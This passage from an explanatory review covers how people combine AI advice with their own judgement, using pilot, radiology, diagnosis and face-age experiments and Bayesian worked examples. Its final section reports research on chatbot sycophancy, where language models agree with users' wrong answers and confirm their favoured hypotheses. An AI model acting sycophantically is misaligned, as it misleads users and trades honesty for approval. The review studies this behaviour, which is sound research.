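Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because participants with more task knowledge had a higher d′ but did not differ in their criterion. However, all the participants were lay people who varied in how much they knew about the puzzle task. A dermatologist with 20 years of experience might respond differently to a recommendation about a skin lesion.

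### A test with professional pilots

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 airline pilots to choose where to land in three simulated flights that couldn't reach their destination. One version of the software recommended up to three airports once the problem occurred. Another gave no recommendations but highlighted possible limitations at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third version combined the two, and a fourth showed the same table of airports without any AI. The study tested an idea related to evaluative AI, but not evaluative AI itself, because the highlights didn't respond to options that the pilots proposed.

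In one flight, Hamburg airport closed and the software favoured Hanover, but it did not account for other Hamburg-bound planes diverting there and filling the airport. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without thinking about this traffic, compared with six who saw only recommendations, four who saw only highlights and three who saw both. Only the difference between recommendations alone and no AI was statistically significant. With eight pilots in each group, the ranking of the three AI versions could easily be due to chance.

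The pilots' comments show how a tool can influence people without recommending anything. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots who didn't see the highlights barely mentioned the runway, while many who did found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. A designer who decides which facts to highlight therefore also influences the decision.

The study also suggests that recommendations can help someone who already has a plan. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already used the highlights to choose an airport in case of an emergency, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their choice.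 The pilots who saw only recommendations had to check the suggested airport from scratch.

### When the user never thinks of the right hypothesis

A tool that evaluates only the user's hypotheses can't help someone who never thinks of the right one. Suppose the ward patient also has low oxygen caused by a blood clot in the lung, but the doctor has considered only infection and pain.

Suppose that before the oxygen reading, the chance of infection is 20%, the chance of a clot is 5%, and the chance of anything else is 75%. Low oxygen occurs in 50% of patients with an infection, 80% of those with a clot and 10% of the rest. The reading is then about three and a half times as common among patients with an infection as among all other patients, so the tool correctly reports strong evidence for infection, and the chance of infection rises to about 47%. But the chance of a clot has also risen, from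 5% to 19%, and the doctor doesn't find out because she never asked about clots. She may end up more confident and less likely to order the test that the patient needs.

Miller's framework partly allows for this. He suggests that a tool could highlight a few likely options, as in his example of a skin-cancer screen that narrows seven diagnoses to three. It could also let users choose first and step in only if its output strongly conflicted with their choice. Some of the pilots likewise thought AI could point out good airports they didn't know well. Both of Miller's suggestions bring back some of the influence that evaluative AI is supposed to avoid, since a shortlist with only one option is a recommendation.

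A shortlist of the most likely diagnoses could also leave out the clot, which is still much less likely than an infection. It would be safer to let the doctor enter her own hypotheses and then add any diagnosis likely enough to justify a test or treatment. The clot would appear on the list at 19% because missing it could be fatal, while a harmless condition with the same probability could be left off. Someone would have to set a threshold for each diagnosis, and doctors might learn to ignore a long list of rare dangers.

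None of the experiments measures how serious this problem is. Le and colleagues showed their participants evidence on every possible price, so nobody had to think of one, and the income and word-puzzle tasks had only two answers. A proper test would use cases in which doctors often overlook the correct diagnosis, and compare a tool that gives evidence only on their hypotheses with one that can also suggest its own. It should also include some illnesses that the software doesn't cover, because neither tool could suggest those.

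## Combining the output with other information

No predictive tool uses every fact about a patient. Suppose the ward screen shows a risk of 20%, and a nurse then tells the doctor that the patient has become confused since breakfast. New confusion is a bad sign in a hospital patient, so the risk is probably higher than 20%. How much higher depends on how much the 20% already reflects the confusion.

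### Updating a prediction with a new fact

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The model's output supplies the old odds, so the likelihood ratio has to compare patients with the same score:

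likelihood ratio = P(confused | deteriorates, score of 20%) / P(confused | stays well, score of 20%)

The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 200 patients who scored 20%. In both, 40 of them go on to deteriorate.

| | Model has no trace of the confusion | Model already reflects most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Confused, of the 40 who deteriorate | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| Confused, of the 160 who stay well | 16 (10%) | 40 (25%) |
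| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.2 |
| New odds | 3 to 4 | 3 to 10 |
| New risk | 12 of 28, or 43% | 12 of 52, or 23% |

The second hospital's ratio is lower because its model gives confused patients higher scores. A confused patient who still scores only 20% must look fairly healthy in other ways.

When intensive care is nearly full and the action threshold is 25%, the first hospital should transfer the patient and the second should keep the patient on the ward. A doctor at the second hospital who applied a ratio of 3 for the confusion would count it twice, because the model's output already reflects it, and would order a needless transfer. This mistake does little harm on its own. With the losses used earlier for a nearly full unit, a transfer at 23% risk has an expected loss of 2.31, compared with 2.08 for staying. But doctors often add several facts at once, and if she double-counted three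 separate facts of this kind, she would put the risk at 87% when it was really 30%.

The rule also applies when the doctor looks for confusion and doesn't find it. At the first hospital, 28 of the 172 patients who aren't confused deteriorate, so their risk is 16%. A doctor who raises the risk estimate for confused patients but leaves everyone else at 20% will overestimate risk on average, even if every increase is correct.

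### What the output already contains

Before adjusting a score, a user can ask what she knows that the score doesn't already reflect. A list of the model's inputs only partly answers this. The ward model may have no field for confusion but still reflect it indirectly, because confused patients often breathe fast or because a worried colleague ordered a blood test that appears in the record. A fact newer than the score can also be partly redundant. The infection that lowered the patient's blood pressure in the morning may also have caused the confusion at noon.

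| What the doctor knows | What went into the score | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's pulse is fast | The same pulse reading | Leave the score as it is |
| The patient is newly confused | Blood pressure and breathing rate, which often change along with confusion | Raise the risk, but by less than confusion alone would justify |
| The patient's daughter says he collapsed last week | Nothing related to it | Count it in full |
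| The pulse sensor had slipped off | A false reading | Correct the reading and run the model again |

A hospital can estimate the remaining likelihood ratio from its records by taking past patients who scored about 20% and checking how many of the confused ones deteriorated. If it has enough records to do this well, it could also add confusion as an input to the model, so that the doctor doesn't have to do the calculation.

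Without such records, she can at least work out how precise her judgment has to be. At a threshold of 25%, the choice for this patient changes when the ratio exceeds 1.33, so she only has to judge whether the confusion clearly adds to the information already in the score.

The same problem arises when the doctor has an overall impression instead of a single new fact. Suppose 8% of ward patients deteriorate, and the doctor's and the model's estimates of this patient's risk are both 20%. If the estimates are based on entirely separate evidence, each multiplies the odds by about 2.9, and the combined risk is 42%. If they are based on the same pulse and blood tests, the combined risk is still 20%.

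When a disease is rare, agreement between a doctor and an AI system can greatly raise the probability that a patient has it, if their judgments rest on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two flags based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if both flags are reactions to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information and the probability remains 6.5%.

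### Radiologists with an AI and a clinical history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well professionals combine a model's output with other information. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each abnormality, the radiologists rated its probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

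The radiologists always had the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also had the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network published in 2019 that uses only the image and gives a probability for each abnormality. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can settle questions that the image leaves open. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely and the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

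Most medical records don't contain a definitive answer for such cases, so five experienced chest specialists at another hospital read every X-ray together with the patient's history. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists.

The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these categories, with a C-statistic of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's report reached 0.88, so the radiologists' reports contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

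The AI's predictions clearly influenced the radiologists, reducing the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't bring them significantly closer to the panel on average. Clinical history reduced their average error relative to the panel by 4.0%. Having both made no significant difference beyond the two separate effects. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Its predictions helped when the predicted probability of an abnormality was close to zero and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and understood how the AI's predictions related to her own evidence would not do worse on average after seeing them,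 because she could always ignore them. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the information incorrectly.

The measured gain from clinical history may be somewhat overstated. The panel had read the same histories, so radiologists who saw them were more likely to agree with the panel, whether or not it was right. However, the results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, and when they left out cases on which the panel was divided.

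### Separating two errors

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log of reported odds = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives the AI's prediction and her own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and uses a likelihood ratio for the prediction that accounts for what she already knows. A radiologist may depart from this in two ways. She may show automation neglect, underweighting the AI relative to her own reading, so that b is smaller than d. She may also show correlation neglect, treating the prediction and her own evidence as independent when they are related, and so use the likelihood ratio the prediction would have if she had no evidence of her own.

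Telling the errors apart is difficult because nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image. The researchers needed the same radiologist to read the same case with and without the AI, so that the reading without it could stand in for what she already knew. One group of 159 radiologists never saw a case twice, so their readings could not be used for this. Another 33 read each of 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats to let them forget. A further 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The two-week gaps seem to have been long enough, since AI predictions from earlier sessions didn't shift later readings towards them.

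The researchers then trained a statistical model to estimate the panel's verdict from both the radiologist's unaided reports and the AI's predictions. From this they got the correct combined probability for each case and how far the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist. They also calculated how far it should have moved someone who treated it as independent evidence, and compared both figures with what radiologists reported when they had the AI. They used other radiologists' readings of the same case to keep slips in a single reading from distorting the weights.

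The version with correlation neglect fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for two versions that allowed for overlap. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. AI evidence that would multiply the odds by 10 if taken alone therefore multiplied the radiologists' odds by only about 1.8.

Double counting can do harm even when a radiologist underweights the AI's prediction. In an invented example, an abnormality appears in 10% of X-rays, a radiologist puts its probability at 60%, and the AI then gives 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the abnormality because it is well above 10%. But suppose the AI usually gives about 70% for images that look this suspicious when the abnormality is present. A prediction of 30% is then a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should go below 60%. With the estimated weights, she instead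 goes up to 67%, which is a smaller mistake than she would make without underweighting but still a move in the wrong direction.

The researchers estimated that the correct and the independent calculations pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings. The AI made radiologists less accurate in these cases, as correlation neglect predicts. If underweighting had been their only error, the AI would have helped them in these cases too, because even too small an adjustment in the right direction improves accuracy.

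The evidence for correlation neglect is therefore fairly strong, although the team did not preregister this part of the analysis, which relies on only 68 radiologists. The degree of underweighting is less certain. In a version of the model that allowed fully for overlap, b was 0.53 instead of 0.26, still well below d. Open distrust of the AI is unlikely to explain the underweighting, since only 16% of participants who answered the closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

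The researchers had told all participants that the AI used only the X-ray, and tested their understanding of the instructions before they began. So the radiologists knew what the prediction was based on and still treated it as independent evidence. Listing a model's inputs on the ward screen may therefore not be enough to prevent double counting.

The radiologists varied widely around these averages, and 48% of them did better with the AI. Reliance may also change with experience, which the experiment didn't test. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This suggests they came to give the AI more weight, though it can't show whether they learned to allow for overlap.

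### How much overlap does harm

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when double counting outweighs the benefit of an AI's information. They split the effect of assistance into two parts:

benefit of AI = value of its new information − loss from using it incorrectly

For someone who combines evidence perfectly, the second part is zero and AI can't do harm. The decision-maker in the model makes one mistake, which is to weight the AI's estimate as if it were independent of her own.

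Suppose a doctor is estimating how many days a patient will spend in hospital. The doctor and the AI each average a number of equally informative facts, and the doctor sees only the AI's final estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the doctor already has. If τ0 is the amount of information in general knowledge about such patients, τH the amount in the doctor's facts and τA the amount in the AI's facts, her average squared error is

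1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the error she would make if the two sets of facts really were separate, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Without the AI, her error is 1/(τ0 + τH).

In the table, the doctor has 30 facts, general knowledge is worth another 30, and she already has two thirds of the AI's facts. The errors are scaled so that someone with only general knowledge has an error of 1.

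| AI's facts (shared with the doctor) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, counting twice | Doctor with AI, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (10) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 30 (20) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 36 (24) | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor's estimates slightly worse, even though it gives her information she lacks. An AI with 30 facts improves her estimates, and the two together do better than either alone. An AI with 36 facts also improves them, but she would do better to adopt its estimate unchanged.

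The general conditions depend on the overlap. If the doctor already has less than half of the AI's facts, assistance always helps, because the AI adds more new information than old. If she has more than half, it helps only when

τA > (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)

In the example, this means more than 20 facts. Above a still higher level of overlap,

λ = 1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH))

or 75% in the example, the doctor with the AI never does better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone.

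A more capable AI won't necessarily overlap less with what the decision-maker already knows. If developers improve it by having it draw more facts from the same records, the shared proportion stays roughly constant. To reduce the overlap, they would have to give it a new kind of data or, as Amin and colleagues suggest, train it to predict what people tend to miss.

They also conclude that as the AI improves, relying on it alone eventually becomes the best option, unless people learn to use it better. This assumes that the AI can obtain enough information. With an overlap of only 10%, it would need about 170 facts to the doctor's 30, and some relevant facts may never be recorded.

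Unlike this imaginary doctor, the radiologists also underweighted the AI. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Bennouna (2026) adds this second error to a similar model with yes-or-no decisions and finds that too little trust can compensate for double counting. In ChatBench, a dataset on people working with language models, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the correct weight. Bennouna estimates that the right level of trust would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

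The ward patient whom doctor and model both put at 20% shows why no fixed level of trust is right. A doctor who treated the model's estimate as independent, but gave it a quarter of its proper weight, would arrive at about 25%. This is a little too high if doctor and model used the same evidence, since the risk is then 20%, and much too low if they used separate evidence, since it is then 42%. Training that only persuaded doctors to trust the model more would therefore improve their estimates when the evidence is separate but worsen them when it is shared.

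### The base rate inside the output

The share of ward patients who deteriorate, 8%, is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome before anyone looks at the individual case. People often give base rates too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a standard example, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 8, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 8 to 99. About 7% of women with a positive result have cancer, but many people, including some physicians, estimate 80%.

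A user has to supply the base rate when a tool shows only a flag. A probability already includes a base rate, which comes from the model's training data. If a disease was much more common in that data than it is among the user's patients, the probability will be too high for them.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested how people respond to such a tool. They showed 46 lay people in the UK lists of symptoms from fictitious patients in Europe and asked whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their minds. They judged 60 cases with each of two AI models.

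The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other model's training data had about nine times as many dengue cases as colds and influenza combined, an example of class imbalance. On new cases with equal numbers of each disease, the first model was right 82% of the time and the second 73%. But in the experiment, participants saw 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model, so that any difference in their behaviour would come from the kind of mistakes rather than the number.

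Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the imbalanced model raised them by more than half. As the imbalanced trials went on, participants also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice for each case, so the tool seems to have changed their expectations as well as their final answers.

Participants were also worse at recognizing when the imbalanced model could help them. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model, but only 12% with the imbalanced one. They resisted the imbalanced model's wrong advice somewhat better, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced model. Perhaps many had noticed that the imbalanced model diagnosed dengue too often and stopped following its advice, even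 when it diagnosed something else.

von Felten and colleagues conclude that the AI's bias and the participants' base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The shift towards dengue is clear, but the explanation is less so. Nobody told the participants which answers were right, and someone who sees a tool diagnose dengue again and again might reasonably decide that dengue is common among these particular patients. The researchers also changed their method for this part of the analysis after registering the study. And because they showed so many wrong diagnoses, the results may not carry over to a tool that is usually right.

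The paper describes the participants as showing little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, because they chose dengue less often than a cold. But the odds of choosing dengue over a cold were still 0.63 to 1. Since the symptoms fit all three diseases, participants following Bayes' rule would almost never have chosen dengue. The participants may have assumed that a quiz with three possible answers would use all of them.

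The balanced model has a base-rate problem too, since dengue made up a third of its training cases. Suppose it rates dengue three times as probable as a cold for some patient. Because the two diseases were equally common in training, the symptoms contribute a likelihood ratio of 3. In a town with 1,000 colds for every case of dengue, the correct odds of dengue against a cold are 3 to 1,000. A doctor there could make this correction in a few seconds, but only if the developers had published how common each disease was in the training data.

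## How a prior hypothesis changes the reading of an output

Suppose a ward screen shows a red flag that is eight times as likely to appear for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who won't. Before seeing it, one doctor suspected a serious infection and put the patient's risk of deterioration at 20%, while her colleague attributed the fast pulse to pain and put the risk at 2%. By Bayes' rule, provided the flag adds to what they already know, her estimate should rise to 67% and his to 14%. If a transfer is warranted above 25%, she should order one and he shouldn't, even though both have read the flag correctly.

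The colleague might instead decide that the flag was probably a false alarm because it didn't fit his hypothesis of pain. If he treated the flag as only twice as probable for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who won't, his estimate would rise to just 4%. His hypothesis would then count twice, once in his starting estimate and again in the weight he gives the flag. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and give it more weight than information that doesn't.

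A hypothesis can also change the output. The colleague might ask a chatbot whether pain could explain a fast pulse and get a list of reasons why it could. A doctor who asked about infection would get a different list. The flag is less affected because the model doesn't use either doctor's opinion as an input. However, a doctor who suspects infection may order blood tests that affect the score.

An observer can't easily tell a sensible response from a biased one, because recognizing that 4% is too low requires knowing how strong the flag is as evidence. People who receive AI advice often don't know that.

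### Advice of unknown reliability

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested how people respond to such advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information.) They showed each of 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. They then gave participants an AI assistant's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let them change their answer.

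Half of the participants received no information about the AI's reliability. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time overall, including about 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. After excluding a few rounds that ran over the time limit, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each with one belief from before the advice and one from after.

Participants kept exactly the same answer 79% of the time. When they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, their belief moved by less than one percentage point on average if the AI agreed, and fell by 20 points if it disagreed. Participants who had put the probability at 10% or less raised it by 29 points when the AI said "over". But those who leaned only slightly toward the opposite answer from the AI's moved by about 8 points.

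The table compares the average response to "More likely Over 21" with the responses that four rules would give. The column for Bayes' rule uses the disclosed rates, which make this advice 2.75 times as probable for someone over 21 as for someone who is not, and treats the advice as separate from the participant's own impression.

| Belief before | Participants' belief after | Bayes' rule | Quasi-Bayesian model | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
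|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | about 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 95% | about 95% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

The quasi-Bayesian model is a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights, close to the one that fitted the radiologists' reports in the chest X-ray experiment. Here the best-fitting weights were 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for the participant's own belief, where 1 would be correct for both. The model fits poorly because it still multiplies the odds. Multiplying the odds by 2.75 changes a belief of 45% a lot and a belief of 2.5% very little, whereas participants did the reverse.

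The contraction rule assumes that each piece of advice suggests a typical belief, and that people move a fixed part of the way towards it. For "More likely Over 21", the best fit was

new belief = 0.70 × old belief + 0.30 × 85%

People whose initial belief is further from 85% therefore change it more. The rule's weakness is that it also lowers a belief of 95%, even though the advice supports that belief.

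Inertial updating avoids this by treating the advice as a condition that a belief should meet. "More likely over 21" means a probability of at least 50%, so anyone already above 50% has no reason to move. Anyone below it moves part of the way to the nearest belief that meets the condition, which is 50% itself:

new belief = 0.44 × old belief + 0.56 × 50%

In the pooled data, both rival models captured over 90% of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42% for the quasi-Bayesian model. But when Kovach and colleagues fitted the three models to each participant separately, the quasi-Bayesian model fit best for 38% of them, more than either rival. Some participants never changed an answer. The average move from 2.5% to 32% could come from a minority who abandoned their first impression and a majority who kept it, in which case hardly anyone would have reasoned as the average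 suggests.

That move could be correct even though Bayes' rule gives 7%. The AI and the participant were judging the same face, so the correct figure depends on how often the AI outputs "over" for faces that look this young to this participant, which the disclosed rates don't show. A move from 2.5% to 32% would be right if, among such faces, the AI were about 18 times as likely to output "over" for a person over 21 as for someone younger. A move from 45% to 53% would be right if it were 1.4 times as likely.

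Participants who knew nothing about the AI's reliability could reasonably have made many different assumptions about it. Bayes' rule forbids only a move away from 0% or 100%. Any other change in belief agrees with the rule under some assumption about how the AI works, so there is no single correct answer to compare people with. Participants sometimes did move away from 0% or 100%, but a person who drags a slider to zero may just mean "very unlikely".

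Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the faces before they saw the AI's advice and 66% afterwards. The AI was correct for about 76% of the faces, so participants would have done better on average by always adopting its answer. Their failure to do so looks more like a general reluctance to change their estimates than confirmation bias, because they changed them most when the AI strongly disagreed.

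Telling people how reliable the AI was made little difference to how they used its advice. People who weren't told estimated that it was right 67% of the time, and those who had seen the true figure estimated 68%. People who thought the AI more accurate did give its advice more weight, and people who were confident in their own judgement gave it less. Printing a model's overall accuracy under each score is therefore unlikely to change much in a hospital where doctors already have a rough idea of it. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable the advice is in cases like the one in front of them, and how much it overlaps with their own information.

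### Accepting advice that agrees

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), writing about public-sector decisions, use the term "selective adherence" for following algorithmic advice when it fits an existing view, such as a stereotype. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) looked for similar behaviour in health care in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. They asked mental-health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis of a written case, then showed them a mock AI triage recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

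Trust and acceptance are different from accuracy, and trusting advice more when it matches one's own diagnosis isn't necessarily a mistake. A psychologist who is usually right has good reason to think that matching advice is more likely to be correct. To show bias, researchers would have to find that she trusted matching advice more than her record justified.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested 81 lay people. Each participant read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant and half disagreed.

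Participants changed their diagnosis in 46% of cases when the AI disagreed and in 1% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, whereas disagreement lowered it by 0.09. They took 6.0 seconds to decide after disagreement and 2.7 seconds after agreement. A human-like voice and a machine-like one had much the same effect, even though participants found them very different.

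Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in the uneven changes in confidence, arguing that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement. This overlooks that people could switch diagnoses. Suppose someone gives one diagnosis a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, and that the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees, the person's confidence should rise to 82%. If it names one of the others, the person should switch to that diagnosis with 61% confidence. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would therefore become more confident in their chosen diagnosis either way, and would gain more after agreement.

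The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed are better evidence of bias. They lowered their confidence by only 0.36 points. If the person in the example had started at 80%, they should also have kept their diagnosis after disagreement, but their confidence should have fallen to 59%, a bigger change than the rise to 95% after agreement. However, the participants who kept their diagnosis may have been those who trusted the AI least, which would have given them less reason to lower their confidence.

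Nobody scored the diagnoses in this experiment as right or wrong, so it can't show whether the AI's influence made people less accurate. The main danger is false confirmation, in which the user and the AI make the same mistake and the user becomes surer of it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample, and an AI figure that matched a mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake.

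People can also agree with a conclusion but not with the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies to each from three AI advisers. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because being present matters. Another recommended the same thing because saying no now would leave room for a bigger career offer later. The third appealed to family but recommended the promotion, because the extra money would support the children.

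In 40% of choices, participants chose to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of their preferred decision, more often than they chose either of the other advisers. This is hard to explain if people only want an adviser to confirm their decision. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with the advice classed as opposite. The dilemmas also have no correct answers, and choosing to consult an adviser doesn't mean following its advice.

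That preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, and they moved towards the adviser that matched both their values and their decision. They also became less willing to use any adviser as the AI's role grew, declining all three 12% of the time for a consultation but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

### When the question shapes the answer

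People's beliefs can influence what they learn from a search engine. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy may search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and then read mostly about risks. A chatbot can strengthen this influence because it writes a new answer to each question. Language models also tend to agree with their users at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train the models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 test of seven model families in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average.

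Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. Their example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and must find the rule behind them. Many people think of a narrow rule, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test it with examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. These examples also fit broader rules, so the player can keep collecting confirmations of a wrong rule.

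Suppose a player considers two rules equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers", and that only one in 100 sets of even numbers goes up by two. She tells a chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. The chatbot chose the example to fit her suggestion and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the example isn't evidence for either rule, and she should still consider them equally likely. If the chatbot had instead picked at random from all the sets the true rule allows, 8-10-12 would have been 100 times as probable under the narrow rule, and she should have become 99% sure of that rule.

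Her mistake is an incorrect assumption about where the example came from. Batista and Griffiths prove a general result about users who make it, provided that they suggest each hypothesis as often as they believe it:

average belief in a hypothesis after the chat = average belief before it

In the example, half the players would suggest the narrow rule and become almost certain of it, and the other half would suggest the broad rule and mostly become certain of that. The group as a whole would be no closer to the truth, but nearly everyone would feel they had learned something.

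The researchers then gave a version of Wason's puzzle to 557 people, who each spent three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each round, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and the chatbot then gave them a new example. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
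|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm. Random examples led to five times as many discoveries, because they often broke the narrow rules that people had in mind. Confidence fell sharply among participants who saw random examples, which was appropriate for the 70% of them who still hadn't found the rule.

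Some of the other differences are less certain. The gap in discoveries between the confirming and conflicting examples could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the gap between the standard chatbot and the conflicting examples was significant only in a one-sided test. More participants dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. If all of those who dropped out had failed, the random group's success rate would still have been around 25%, so dropout probably doesn't explain its advantage. The task was also abstract, and because no group worked without a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone.

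Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their decision.

The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that did not. Yet participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had the chat than if they did not. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

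This is probably because the chatbot flattered people but also told them things they hadn't considered. In the tasks with correct answers, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Many of the other tasks depended on personal preferences, so it is unclear whether moving closer together was an improvement there. Participants felt more confident after the chat in both kinds of task, but people in Wason's puzzle also became more confident without getting closer to the answer.

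When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more agreeable, it moved people away from their initial leanings less than the standard version did, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chat did. Users also found the more agreeable version less useful and less enjoyable.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. In Wason's puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, so choosing them to fit the user's rule removed most of their value. In the decision tasks, even a one-sided reply could explain how an investment works or mention a risk. A doctor who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug is in a situation closer to the decision tasks. But if she asks it to support a diagnosis she already favours, her situation is closer to Wason's puzzle, and she would do better to ask what could explain the patient's symptoms, or to use a tool that sets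 out the evidence on several hypotheses.

### Identical data under different labels

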